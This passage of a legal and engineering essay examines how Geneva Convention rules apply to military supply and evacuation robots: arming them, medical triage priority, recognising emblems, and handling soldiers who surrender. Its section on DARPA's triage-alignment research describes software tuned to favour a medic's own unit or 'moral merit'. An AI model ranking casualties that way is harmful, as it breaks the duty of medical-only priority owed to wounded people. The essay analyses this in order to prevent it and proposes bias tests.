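The U.S. Army's *Army statement on MEDEVAC issue* (2012) adds that the red cross marking reserves scarce aircraft for medical work, and that armed medical helicopters would still need escorts. Callahan, an Army evacuation pilot writing in War on the Rocks, agrees that a landing zone too dangerous for an unarmed helicopter requires a gunship rather than door guns. A crew member also can't put pressure on a wound while firing a machine gun.

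*MEDEVAC and the Future* (Barrett, 2018) proposes removing the crosses from evacuation aircraft but still using orders to reserve the aircraft for evacuation. Barrett, an Army colonel, reports that one unit's medical helicopters came under fire 57 times in six months in Afghanistan. A possible benefit of removing the crosses is that the aircraft could be armed, but Barrett doesn't think this should drive the decision.

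Both camps largely assumed that an army must choose between marking a helicopter with the red cross and arming it with machine guns. An article in Small Wars Journal argued that only Army policy prevented the helicopters from being armed, since the Conventions allow guns on aircraft without the emblem. An army with evacuation robots has the same choice. It can arm a robot like any other military vehicle if it gives up the robot's medical assignment and emblem, and accepts that the enemy may lawfully attack the robot.

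The helicopter argument that a gun would occupy a crew member's hands doesn't apply to a robot, which has no crew aboard, but the argument about weight does. A gun and mount weighing 60 kilograms, to take an invented figure, would use up 20 to 30% of a typical load. The argument for escorts is stronger for robots than for helicopters, because Ukrainian crews often fly armed drones above an evacuation already, and Article 22 expressly allows an escort for a unit without armed orderlies. The escort is a lawful target, so it should keep its distance from the patient.

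### Rules that come with the gun

Much of the law that doesn't apply to an unarmed evacuation robot applies once it carries a gun. Firing the gun at the enemy is an attack, even in self-defence, so whoever fires it must follow the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. If software decides whether to fire, the people who deploy it must ensure that its use complies with those rules.

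Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force.

Retter's non-lethal options need checking too. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using riot-control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, and a 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. A loudspeaker or a smoke screen would be easier to approve.

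Another restriction is that the emblem may not be used to feign protected status in order to kill or injure an adversary, which Gillard explains is perfidy. For example, an army would commit perfidy if it sent out a robot marked with a red cross to lure a patrol within range of the robot's gun.

A robot assigned to medical work should therefore carry no gun. When enemy soldiers approach, it should stop, announce in their language that it carries a casualty, and let them search it. If they start shooting at the patient, the driver should try to get away, using smoke if the robot has it. A driver who mistakes a search for an attack and flees can still stop a minute later and let the soldiers search the robot.

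## Collecting and sorting the wounded without favouring one side

Suppose a robot with room for one casualty reaches two wounded soldiers, one from each side. The soldiers who sent it will usually want their own comrade back first, but the law of armed conflict lets them choose the comrade only for medical reasons. The law states this rule far more firmly than its rules on what is "excessive" or "feasible", and an engineer can come close to testing directly whether a robot follows it.

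### Duties to collect and to treat

The First Geneva Convention (*1949 Geneva Convention I*, 1949) deals separately with collecting the wounded and treating them. At all times, and particularly after an engagement, Article 15 requires the parties to take "all possible measures" without delay to search for the wounded and sick, collect them and ensure their adequate care. It makes no exception for enemy wounded.

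Article 12 requires a party to care for the wounded in its power without adverse distinction, so it may not treat anyone worse because of nationality, race, religion, political opinions or a similar criterion. Under the same article, "only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment".

Article 10 of *Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* covers all the wounded, including civilians, without specifying which side has them in its power. They must receive the care their condition requires "to the fullest extent practicable", and nobody may distinguish between them except on medical grounds.

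The words "possible" and "practicable" limit how much help a force must give. Gillard cites a claims commission that in 2003 found Eritrea not liable for failing to treat Ethiopian prisoners at the front, where troops had little medical training or equipment. But the ban on adverse distinction is absolute. A medic with one dressing left may have to leave someone untreated, but may not choose that person because of the side they are on.

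A robot that fetches casualties doesn't fit neatly under either article. A lawyer could argue that Article 12 governs the order of treatment, not the order of collection, and that an enemy soldier lying in a field isn't yet in anyone's power. This argument is most useful to the United States, which hasn't ratified the Protocol. But it doesn't fit the rule's purpose, because collecting a casualty two hours late also delays treatment by two hours. Demeyere, Henckaerts and colleagues (2016), in *The updated ICRC Commentary on the Second Geneva Convention*, read the matching duty at sea as covering a party's own and enemy personnel without discrimination. A cautious specification therefore applies the medical rule from the moment the software registers a casualty.

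Armies have more freedom over which civilians they accept as patients. The British manual, which Gillard quotes, requires military medical services to accept civilian wounded only as far as practicable, and lets a field hospital that expects a battle send non-urgent cases elsewhere. According to the Danish manual, there are no grounds for treating soldiers and civilians differently when the need is acute. There is general agreement that a force may not discriminate once it has a patient in its control. For a robot, this must include anyone on its deck.

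Even if the software sorts its list of casualties fairly, the army could keep enemy soldiers off the list. The specification therefore has to define who goes on the list as well as how the software ranks them.

### When no rescuer is at risk

Stretcher-bearers may die crossing open ground to reach a wounded enemy. Rego describes officers who have reasoned that one enemy's life isn't worth risking four of their own people, whose loss would also harm the unit's later patients. Rego thinks armies have come to accept the practice of not attempting such rescues, even though it contradicts the Geneva Conventions.

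A force that sends a robot instead of soldiers to collect enemy wounded risks mainly equipment. Rego asks whether one wounded opponent is "worth $35,000 in equipment and a small operational security risk". The security risk is what the enemy might learn by watching the robot. If danger to rescuers was the reason for leaving enemy wounded behind, and a robot removes most of that danger, then the duty to collect them applies again and armies should budget for it.

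The average cost per mission is lower than Rego's figure, which assumes that the army loses the robot. If a robot lasts three or four missions, as is usual on active sectors, each mission costs roughly $10,000.

Some danger remains, however. Rego concedes that the limited range of drones leaves their operators vulnerable. A three-hour evacuation with a reconnaissance drone overhead gives the enemy plenty of time to look for both crews. A simple tracked platform can't lift an unconscious person, so somebody has to go out to help any casualty who can't climb aboard.

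Robots are also scarce, and a trip to fetch an enemy soldier may use up a quarter or a third of a robot's working life. Scarcity can justify leaving some of the wounded where they are, but not choosing them by uniform. It is harder to weigh a wounded enemy against 250 kilograms of shells waiting for the same robot, because Article 12 sets priorities only among patients. One standard is what the brigade does for its own soldiers. If it would delay the shells to fetch one of them with a given wound, it can hardly call the same trip impossible for an enemy soldier with that wound, provided the route is no more dangerous.

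The strongest reply to Rego is that the duty always depended on the circumstances. Demeyere and colleagues describe "all possible measures" as an obligation of conduct, which a party meets by acting with due diligence and assessing in good faith what it can do. *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* (2016), the ICRC's commentary on the main treaty rule for civil wars, explains that the duty to collect the wounded doesn't require anyone to put lives at risk, or to do the impossible when resources are scarce. So, contrary to Rego's suggestion, an army that left a wounded enemy under heavy fire wasn't necessarily breaking the law.

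The same reasoning makes the duty stricter when circumstances improve. According to the commentary, a party that can evacuate the wounded by air or any other means "without great risk to its personnel" must do so, even during an engagement. If it has significant resources, it must also deploy them as far as is reasonable. Demeyere and colleagues mention unmanned aircraft among the technologies that can change what is possible at sea.

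Rego is therefore right that an army can't use the danger to stretcher-bearers as an excuse when it no longer needs to send them. But the essay goes too far in suggesting that the Conventions were written with expensive rescues in mind and don't accommodate expense as an excuse, since the commentary takes available resources into account. Article 15 applies to the robots an army has, but it doesn't set how many the army must buy.

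Even a force that can't spare a robot may have other options. A drone can drop a medical kit. The force can also pass on the casualty's position to someone able to help, which Demeyere and colleagues suggest for a warship that has hit a distant vessel and can't reach the survivors. A specification could require the following:

- When a drone operator or the software spots a wounded person from any side, the system records the place and time and alerts the medical staff.
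- The staff then send a robot, drop a kit, pass on the position, or record why they could do none of these.
- When a robot collects an enemy casualty, the crew starts the record that Article 16 requires, with the person's name, number, wounds and place of capture as far as they can find them out.
- The robot takes the casualty to medical care by the quickest safe route. The commentary forbids lengthening an enemy patient's journey for non-medical reasons, so the robot may not stop at an interrogation post on the way.

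### DARPA's In the Moment programme

Urgency doesn't settle every case, and experienced medics disagree about the hard ones. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether software can decide such cases as a particular person would. According to Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme aims to build decision-making software for battlefield triage that shares key attributes with trusted humans, and to score how closely the two match. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the software.

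The researchers first give a person a series of short scenarios, each forcing a choice that reveals one attribute. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) turned each person's answers into a probability distribution instead of a single score, because someone who generally favours one kind of choice won't make it every time. They then measured how much that distribution differed from the software's. Participants later rated decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine had made them.

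Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* explains how one developer adjusts the software. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a simple formula picks the option whose rating is closest to a target. In an invented example, the target is a medic's preference for their own unit, which is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model rates "treat our soldier first" at 0.9 and "treat the other soldier first" at 0.1, the formula picks the first option because its rating is closer to 0.8.

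The programme's evaluation team tested four attributes, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, define as follows:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone prioritises patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone prioritises patients according to how closely they are associated with that person's own military unit.
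- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when triage becomes dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating those already found.

The team recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, including 52 combat medics, and reported results for 64 of them. It measured the participants' attributes, then showed them decisions made by software aligned with them, software aligned with a very different target, and unaligned baseline software. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

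The aligned software matched its targets better than the baseline on each of the four attributes and on real participants' profiles, which combined all four. This advantage held for different language models. The assessments also predicted how people behaved in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated.

People trusted software more when it decided as they did, but the effect was modest. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several at once, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. The effect on delegation was clearer: when participants had to delegate to either the aligned software or the baseline, they chose the aligned software 85% of the time. Kitware gives 85% as the target for the programme's second phase, up from 60% in the first. The second phase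 aims for delegation without a human supervising each decision, and extends the work to cyber defence.

Earlier results were less consistent. Cohn and colleagues tested two other attributes on 32 participants and found no significant link between alignment and trust for either. After they revised the scenarios, the link appeared for "volume of life", a preference for saving as many people as possible. For "quality of life", a preference for patients likely to recover good function, it appeared only when they rescored the same data by a new method, which is weaker evidence than a new experiment.

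### When the medic favours their own unit

If the software learns from a medic with a high affiliation focus, it will favour patients from the medic's unit, and the medic will probably trust it more as a result. But Article 12 forbids moving those patients ahead of someone in more urgent need. Only urgent medical reasons can justify priority, so the rule protects a soldier from another battalion of the same army as well as an enemy.

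Sorting patients by merit causes the same problem. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a triage scenario with an injured thief and a less seriously injured person who tried to stop the theft. The baseline software prioritised the thief, whose injuries were more severe. When researchers aligned it to reward "moral desert", it prioritised the other person, and its output cited that person's greater "moral merit". If the thief were an enemy soldier who had just sprung an ambush, treating the less seriously injured person first for that reason would be unlawful.

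Researchers have treated group loyalty as an adjustable setting for some time. The dataset in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) includes fairness as an attribute and describes low fairness as favouring friends, people of high status or members of one's own group. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses both high and low fairness as targets for military triage, so software that meets the low-fairness target may be doing what the Convention prohibits.

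DARPA doesn't claim that any of these attributes is good. Its *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* describes an attribute as something beyond competence and expertise that shapes an expert's decision in a dilemma. DARPA has no fixed list of attributes and is looking for ones that predict trust. It wants difficult decisions on which experts often disagree, not tasks with a clear right answer, and notes that novices may face such decisions when no expert is available.

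This is a reasonable basis for research. A study that left out affiliation couldn't show how strongly it sways medics, and an army could use the results to train them better. But medics can disagree about a question the law has already settled, and their trust in software that favours their own side doesn't show that its decisions are lawful.

The other two attributes concern how a medic divides time between searching and treating, and how much weight the medic gives to personal safety. The law requires both searching for the wounded and caring for them but doesn't say how to divide the time, so software could reasonably follow an experienced medic's preference. Personal safety is a legitimate concern for a medic, whom the law doesn't require to die for a patient. A robot with nobody aboard has no life to protect, so if it copied the medic's caution, it could abandon a casualty even though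 no medic was at risk.

An army that adopts this kind of software should therefore remove affiliation and merit as factors. Setting them to zero might not be enough. If the model counts every decision to treat a friendly soldier first as a sign of affiliation, software with a target of zero could pass over that soldier even when he or she is bleeding faster. It is safer to withhold which side each patient is on from the part of the software that ranks them. Another part can keep that information for tasks that need it, such as searching a prisoner for weapons.

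### A swap test

A preference for one's own side can put a less urgent patient first. Suppose Patient A has an urgency of 0.8 and wears the enemy's uniform, while Patient B has an urgency of 0.6 and is a friendly soldier. The software ranks patients by urgency but adds a bonus, *b*, for anyone on its own side. B's score is then 0.6 + *b*, so B goes first whenever *b* is more than 0.2. A tester can find a bonus this large by checking whether the software ranks B ahead of A.

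Under Article 12, only medical facts may determine the order in which the wounded are treated. If a tester swaps their uniforms and changes nothing else, the order must therefore stay the same.

| Bonus | Uniforms | Score of A | Score of B | Who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Either way round | 0.8 | 0.6 | A |
| 0.3 | A enemy, B friendly | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |
| 0.3 | Swapped | 1.1 | 0.6 | A |
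| 0.1 | A enemy, B friendly | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |
| 0.1 | Swapped | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |

With a bonus of 0.3, the swap changes the order and the software fails the test. With a bonus of 0.1, the software is still biased, but the order stays the same because the bonus is smaller than the difference in the two patients' urgency. A single pair of patients can therefore reveal only a bonus larger than that difference.

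The requirement should therefore cover the scores as well as the order, and changing a patient's uniform must not change any patient's score. If the software produces no scores, testers need many pairs of patients with nearly equal urgency. When two patients are equally urgent, even a tiny bonus for one side decides who goes first, so the software should break ties at random.

A longer list of casualties needs more versions. Six casualties, each in one of two uniforms, give 64 combinations, which a computer can run quickly. The order must be the same for all of them.

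*The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) reports that the language model Qwen ranked a hand injury above an ear complaint in a list of ten items, but picked the ear complaint in 199 of 200 runs when it had to choose between just those two. The other patients on a list can evidently affect how a model compares two of them. A swap test of a language model must therefore keep the same patients, in the same order and with the same descriptions, or the tester may mistake this effect for bias. The test must also be repeated, because the model's answers may vary between runs.

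The test should also start with the camera image, because software that detects blood less reliably on one side's camouflage will underestimate the urgency of that side's wounds before the ranking begins. Testers can photograph the same actors with the same simulated wounds in both uniforms, then check that the urgency estimates match within the normal variation between photographs.

### Proxies for the uniform

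Software can pass this test and still favour one side, because other information often reveals whose soldier a casualty is.

Suppose friendly soldiers wear trackers that transmit their position and pulse, and the software assigns an urgency of 0.5 to anyone without one. An enemy soldier whose true urgency is 0.8 then scores 0.5 and ranks below a friendly soldier who scores 0.6. Putting the enemy soldier in a friendly uniform does not change the score, because the soldier still has no tracker. The software therefore passes the swap test, and the tester will detect the bias only if the trackers are swapped too.

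Switching off the trackers would remove the bias, but more friendly soldiers would die. Collecting more information about everyone else is better. The software could request a drone to view any casualty whose condition is unknown, and treat that person as urgent until someone has checked. The time of the first report can also act as a proxy for which side a casualty is on, because friendly soldiers can radio the aid post and enemy soldiers can't.

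Distance is harder to deal with, because it can be a genuine medical factor. Say the friendly soldier is 500 metres from the aid post, the enemy soldier is 1.5 kilometres away, and a robot that drives at eight kilometres an hour can carry only one of them. Ignoring loading time, the two possible orders work out as follows:

| Order | Friendly soldier arrives after | Enemy soldier arrives after |
|---|---|---|
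| Friendly soldier first | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Enemy soldier first | 30 minutes | 22.5 minutes |

Collecting the friendly soldier first delays the enemy soldier by 7.5 minutes, while collecting the enemy soldier first delays the friendly soldier by 22.5 minutes. A medic could choose to collect the friendly soldier first on purely medical grounds if the enemy soldier is likely to survive the wait. If waiting would probably kill the enemy soldier but not the friendly one, the robot should collect the enemy soldier first, even though that trip is longer.

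A flat penalty for distance ignores what the delay would do to each patient. At 0.3 per kilometre, the enemy soldier's score falls to 0.35 and the friendly soldier's to 0.45. A force's own wounded will often lie closer to its aid posts, so the penalty works much like an affiliation bonus. Distance should affect the ranking only through how the expected time to treatment would affect each patient. Danger on the route can still affect whether a trip is possible, but the software must accept the same risk for both sides.

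Testers should list everything that tends to differ between the sides, such as trackers, radios, language and location, and vary each item separately and then together. Any resulting change in the order of casualties needs a medical explanation. Once the system is in service, medical staff should compare waiting times for friendly and enemy casualties with similar wounds at similar distances. A persistent gap could mean that the system is using a proxy for side that the testers missed.

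### Sending the lightly wounded back first

An army can also break the rule on medical priority without favouring either side. A commander short of soldiers may want medics to start with those who can soon fight again. Cohn and colleagues give returning to duty as an example of the good recovery that a high "quality of life" score favours. Their first study, of ten people, also measured how much participants prioritised the mission's success.

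Suppose a surgeon has one free hour and two patients. One is bleeding in the abdomen and has a 10% chance of survival without surgery, but 70% with it. The other has a hand wound that can safely wait, but could fire a rifle again tomorrow if treated now. Software would choose the first patient if it maximises survivors, but the second if it maximises the number of soldiers fit for duty tomorrow.

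Article 12 permits only the first choice. The ICRC's commentary on *Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949* applies the same principle in civil wars, where a party would violate its duty of care by insisting that lightly wounded fighters go ahead of civilians or others in urgent need.

The treaty contains no exception for wounded soldiers who could return to the fight. The best argument for one is that everyone may depend on those soldiers. If the position falls because two machine-gunners are waiting for stitches, the patient on the operating table might die as well. But the enemy must care for any wounded it captures, and the commander has lawful alternatives that don't take care away from a patient who needs it more urgently. Other soldiers can dress minor wounds while the surgeon operates, and a lightly wounded soldier who is fit to fight can return to the line and be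 treated later.

Treating the most severely wounded first isn't always right. If one patient will almost certainly die even with an hour of surgery, and the same hour would save three others, choosing the three is a medical decision. The Danish manual that Gillard quotes describes triage as helping as many people as possible as quickly as possible.

A specification should therefore have the software order patients by how much treatment would improve their survival and health, regardless of rank, military job or expected date of return to duty. The uniform swap wouldn't catch software that favours one soldier over another on the same side for military reasons, so testers also need to change a patient from a cook to a machine-gunner and check that the order stays the same.

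## Recognising emblems, civilians and people who surrender

Attackers use the principle of distinction to decide what to fire at. A supply or evacuation robot is unarmed, so for its designers distinction means recognising whom the robot has met and responding correctly, whether by giving way, calling for help or reporting a surrender. Most mistakes cause a delay of a few minutes, but they do far more harm if someone else uses the robot's guess to choose a target.

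### What to assume in doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Protocol I, a person counts as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who isn't sure whether a house, a school or another normally civilian object is being used to contribute to military action must presume that it isn't.

Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers its presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that it doesn't override the commander's duty to protect their own troops. The United States has denied that the presumptions are customary law. But under the 2023 revision of the Department of Defense's manual, commanders are to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are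 military objectives.

Both presumptions restrict attacks, so they don't directly govern a robot that only drives. They are still good defaults, and Britain's exception for the safety of troops hardly matters when the robot carries none. When moving, the robot should treat everyone it meets as a civilian. When reporting, its software should label people "unidentified" until a human has identified them. Otherwise, a friendly patrol might be ambushed by people the software had labelled civilians, or a gunner might shell a family it had labelled soldiers.

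Small drones raise the same problem. Greenwood points out that journalists, aid workers and soldiers fly the same consumer models, and asks how the presumption about objects would apply to these drones. A robot that detects one should report its position without stating who owns it.

Article 41 forbids attacks on anyone hors de combat, which means people in the power of the other side, people who clearly express an intention to surrender, and people too badly wounded or sick to defend themselves. They lose this protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The rule covers anyone whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. A supply robot's camera can therefore affect what its army ought to know. If an operator has watched a soldier wave a white shirt for two minutes, the army will struggle to argue that nobody could have known the soldier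 was surrendering.

### Emblems a sensor can read

Article 18 of the Protocol requires each party to try to adopt methods for recognising medical units and transports that use the emblem or distinctive signals. Software that detects emblems would be one such method, but painted crosses are easy to miss. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) shows two nearly identical British armoured vehicles, one for engineers and one for medics, which an observer can tell apart only by a few small crosses.

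They propose an emblem that works across many frequencies. The ranges below are their rough estimates, and weather, terrain and transmitter power would change all of them.

| Marking | Approximate range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Painted sign | 100 metres | A camera must have a clear view of it |
| Infrared marking | 100 metres | Other heat sources interfere |
| Radio tag (RFID) | Metres to kilometres | Walls and other radio signals block it |
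| Radar beacon | 1 to 100 kilometres | It needs a large antenna |
| Radio broadcast | 10 to 1,000 kilometres | It carries little data |

The proposal is aimed mainly at autonomous weapons fired from far away. For a hospital it would work like this:

1. The hospital constantly sends out a radar signal containing its position and a secure code.
2. An approaching weapon picks up the signal and uses satellite navigation to work out where it is in relation to the hospital.
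3. The weapon asks a database whether a protected site is registered at that position and whether the code is genuine.
4. It sends a radio query to a tag at the hospital.
5. If the tag answers, the weapon breaks off the attack.

Step 3 fails for an ambulance because no database can list a moving vehicle's position in advance. Long-range signals would also tell the enemy where the ambulance is. Hinck and colleagues therefore recommend short-range tags or visual emblems for vehicles. These suit a ground robot well enough, since at eight kilometres an hour it takes 45 seconds to cover 100 metres and has plenty of time to pull over. A missile flying at 250 metres a second covers the same distance in less than half a second.

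People are harder to mark than vehicles. One suggestion is to put a radio tag on every portable weapon in the world, so that a machine would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This usefully makes protection the default, as Article 50 does, but a soldier could gain protection by snapping the tag off their weapon. Another suggestion is to train software to recognise wounded and surrendering people from their posture and body heat. Hinck and colleagues concede that soldiers could work out which movements lead the software to classify someone as wounded, and practise them.

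The ICRC is developing a narrower digital emblem, which would mark computer systems and data, such as a hospital's patient records, so that hackers working for a party to the conflict know to leave them alone. D'Cunha and Vignati (2026), in *IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem*, explain that the ICRC wants anyone to be able to check for the emblem without alerting its bearer, as a soldier with binoculars can today. The ICRC also wants no central body to control the emblem's use, because each side's competent authority already decides when to show the physical emblem.

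The cross-frequency proposal conflicts with both. In step 4 the weapon reveals itself to the hospital by sending a query, which few armies would accept. Hinck and colleagues also want a central, neutral authority, preferably the ICRC, that could revoke the emblems of a side that misused them. The ICRC's approach fits existing law better, but because each side controls its own emblems, it relies on the side misusing them to revoke them.

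Nobody can implement the digital emblem yet because its technical standard is unfinished. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, must settle the requirements, then an architecture, and only then a protocol (IETF, *Digital Emblems (diem)* charter). The IETF scheduled the final round of comments on the requirements for November 2025, but they were still a draft in July 2026 (Linker, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Digital Emblems*, 2026). The ICRC launched the project's second phase that month (Order of Malta, *Global Launch of the Digital Emblem Project, Phase II*, 2026). The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, plans a technical report for January 2028 (ITU, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*). States would then have to bring the emblem into the law, perhaps by amending an existing treaty.

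For now, a specification can require a robot to recognise the painted emblem and the light and radio signals the Protocol already provides for. It can also require software that engineers can update when new signals are introduced.

### Forged signals and perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to believe that the law entitles them to protection, or obliges them to give it, while intending to betray that trust. It is perfidy to pretend to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian in order to get close enough to shoot someone. Camouflage and decoys are lawful ruses because they don't exploit trust in the law. Article 38 bans improper use of the red cross and the other emblems, even if nobody is hurt.

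The rules against perfidy protect people better than they protect robots. If an enemy soldier pretends to be wounded so that a supply robot stops, then steals its load, that probably isn't perfidy, because the soldier hasn't killed, injured or captured anyone. If the soldier instead waits for the operator to send a medic and shoots the medic, it clearly is. An operator can also commit perfidy, for instance by promising enemy soldiers safety over the robot's loudspeaker and then having a drone kill them when they come out.

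Digital certificates could make forgery harder. They are the signed files that a web browser uses to check that a website is genuine, and a trusted authority can issue and revoke them. A certificate usually takes up one to two kilobytes, so it may be too big for a passive radio tag, which holds about one kilobyte. A certificate also proves only that an authority issued the emblem, not that the vehicle contains patients, and a driver could move a genuine tag to an ammunition lorry.

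An unarmed robot that gives way to a forged emblem loses a little time, but a weapon that breaks off its attack for the same reason may lose the target and be shot down. The temptation to forge signals will therefore grow if weapons start responding to them. Jamming can also block a genuine signal, making an ambulance appear unmarked.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an emblem detector raises an alarm for 95% of vehicles that carry the emblem and, mistakenly, for 2% of those that don't. If 1% of vehicles are marked, then out of 10,000 vehicles the detector would produce these results:

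| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Unmarked | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| All vehicles | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, about 32%, are right. The detector makes few mistakes per vehicle, but there are so many unmarked vehicles that 2% of them outnumber all the marked ones.

These errors are tolerable for a supply robot. If it pulls over for 30 seconds at every alarm, the 198 false alarms will delay it by a total of 99 minutes over 10,000 encounters. It will also miss five marked vehicles, so it should give way to any vehicle on a narrow road, even when no alarm sounds.

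Suppose the robot passes its sightings to a targeting cell, the staff who choose what to strike. The detector misses one marked vehicle in twenty, and this is the figure that matters to an ambulance crew. The staff will be tempted to rely on the absence of an alarm instead, because 99.95% of the vehicles that raise no alarm are unmarked. That percentage is high mostly because marked vehicles are rare. A broken detector that never raised an alarm would still classify 99% of the vehicles correctly. On a road to a hospital, where perhaps 30% of vehicles are marked, about one in 47 of the vehicles that raise no alarm would be carrying the emblem.

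Checking again may not help much, because mud that hides a cross in one image will usually hide it in the next. A second look would cut the misses from five in a hundred to one in four hundred only if its errors were independent of the first look's.

Even a perfect emblem detector couldn't show that a vehicle may be attacked, because some protected ambulances are unmarked and ordinary family cars carry no emblem. Planners must still verify that the vehicle is a military objective, and the absence of a red cross is not evidence that it is.

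The ICRC supports tools that recognise emblems, provided a human still makes the legal judgement. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other information casts doubt on it. A robot that shares its sightings should therefore report every possible emblem to the targeting cell immediately, with the image. Its software should never display "clear" or "no protected vehicles".

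### Surrendering to a robot

Soldiers already surrender to machines, although the documented cases involve armed ones. In July 2025 a Ukrainian assault brigade announced that it had used only drones and ground robots to capture Russian soldiers. Fratsyvir (2025), in *In historic feat, Ukraine's 3rd Brigade captures Russian troops*, relays the brigade's account that machines carrying explosives destroyed Russian bunkers and that the survivors surrendered as another robot approached. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* (2025) adds that the Russians wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender, and that Ukrainian forces saw the message through a drone. Aerial drones then guided two soldiers to Ukrainian lines.

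People were much closer in an operation the following winter, which a platoon commander described to the Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal. Several drones and a robot with a heavy machine gun fired on a group of Russians for five to seven minutes, while Ukrainian scouts stayed near enough to talk to them. Four or five Russians then shouted that they wanted to surrender. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, report a far bigger claim from autumn 2026, that Ukraine used armed robots behind Russian lines in an operation that led to over 250 captures. The Ukrainian army's video shows soldiers guarding the prisoners, but CNN couldn't verify it.

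In all these accounts, people were watching or soon took charge. But a supply robot might meet a surrendering soldier when nobody else is within five kilometres. It could relay the surrender, wait, lead the soldier to safety or carry them. The law is clearest about relaying the surrender.

Article 41 protects the soldier from the moment they clearly express an intention to surrender, but nearby drone pilots may still attack if they don't know about it. The operator should therefore tell every unit that might fire. An attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres in under a minute, so sending the alert should take a single button press. Software can help by flagging raised hands, white cloth or discarded weapons to the operator. It should also flag anything written, because a detector trained only on raised hands would have missed the cardboard.

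If the link is down, the robot can't relay anything, and a soldier might leave cover to surrender to a machine that nobody is watching. A light and a short printed notice could show whether an operator is connected. The robot should also save the images and send them as soon as the link returns.

Waiting beside a surrendering soldier is often a bad idea for a robot full of shells, because the robot is a lawful target and the soldier's own side may attack them both. The operator should direct the soldier to the nearest cover and back the robot away, while keeping the soldier in view through the robot's camera or a drone.

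An empty robot can lead a surrendering soldier who is able to walk, once the operator has warned the troops along the route. The soldier should leave all weapons behind and follow at a distance in the robot's tracks. Nobody may send a prisoner ahead to test for mines. Instructions can be very simple, and printing them on cards in the enemy's language would cost almost nothing. *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how Ukrainian operators sent a robot to fetch a 77-year-old woman from the ruins of Lyman, with a message attached that read "grandma, sit down".

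Robots should carry prisoners who can't walk, or who would spend too long in the open if they did. Ukraine's security service has carried at least one Russian prisoner from the front by robot, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian soldiers evacuate Russian POW using ground robot* (2026). Kohanets, in *Ukrainian Special Forces Use Robotic Ground Vehicle to Transport Captured Russian Soldier*, identifies the robot as a model equipped with a 12.7-millimetre machine gun. An unarmed robot would be better where one is available, because a gun attracts fire and the prisoner could reach it. Any straps should have a quick release so that the prisoner can get off if the robot catches fire.

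### Evacuating prisoners or letting them go

Article 19 of the Third Geneva Convention requires a party to a conflict to move prisoners of war out of danger as soon as possible after capture. The party may temporarily keep back only those whose wounds or sickness make moving riskier than staying, and it may not expose prisoners to unnecessary danger while they wait. Article 20 requires it to evacuate them humanely, in conditions similar to those for its own troops, and to give them food, water and medical attention. An army that moves its own soldiers by robot may therefore move prisoners that way too, with the same precautions.

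Prisoners can be killed during an evacuation. NV's *Robot helps wounded Ukrainian soldier evacuate with Russian POW* describes a wounded Ukrainian soldier near Kostyantynivka who was sheltering with two Russian prisoners when a supply robot reached them. Russian forces spotted the group as it left and attacked with artillery and FPV drones. A drone killed one prisoner and damaged the robot's wheel. The Ukrainian and the other prisoner hid for the rest of the day, and a second robot and an evacuation team later helped bring them out.

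"As soon as possible" therefore can't mean moving a prisoner immediately, regardless of any threat overhead. If the prisoner has decent shelter, the ban on exposing prisoners to unnecessary danger supports waiting for darkness or fog. Meanwhile, the operator could send water and dressings and find out whether the prisoner is wounded. The order of evacuation may depend on people's wounds, but not on which side they are on.

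Under Article 41(3), a force that captures prisoners in unusual conditions of combat that prevent their evacuation must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. The usual example is a patrol deep in enemy territory that can neither guard its prisoners nor take them along. A lone supply robot is in much the same position. But if the army has a second robot that could make the trip, it can hardly call evacuation impossible just because it might lose that robot.

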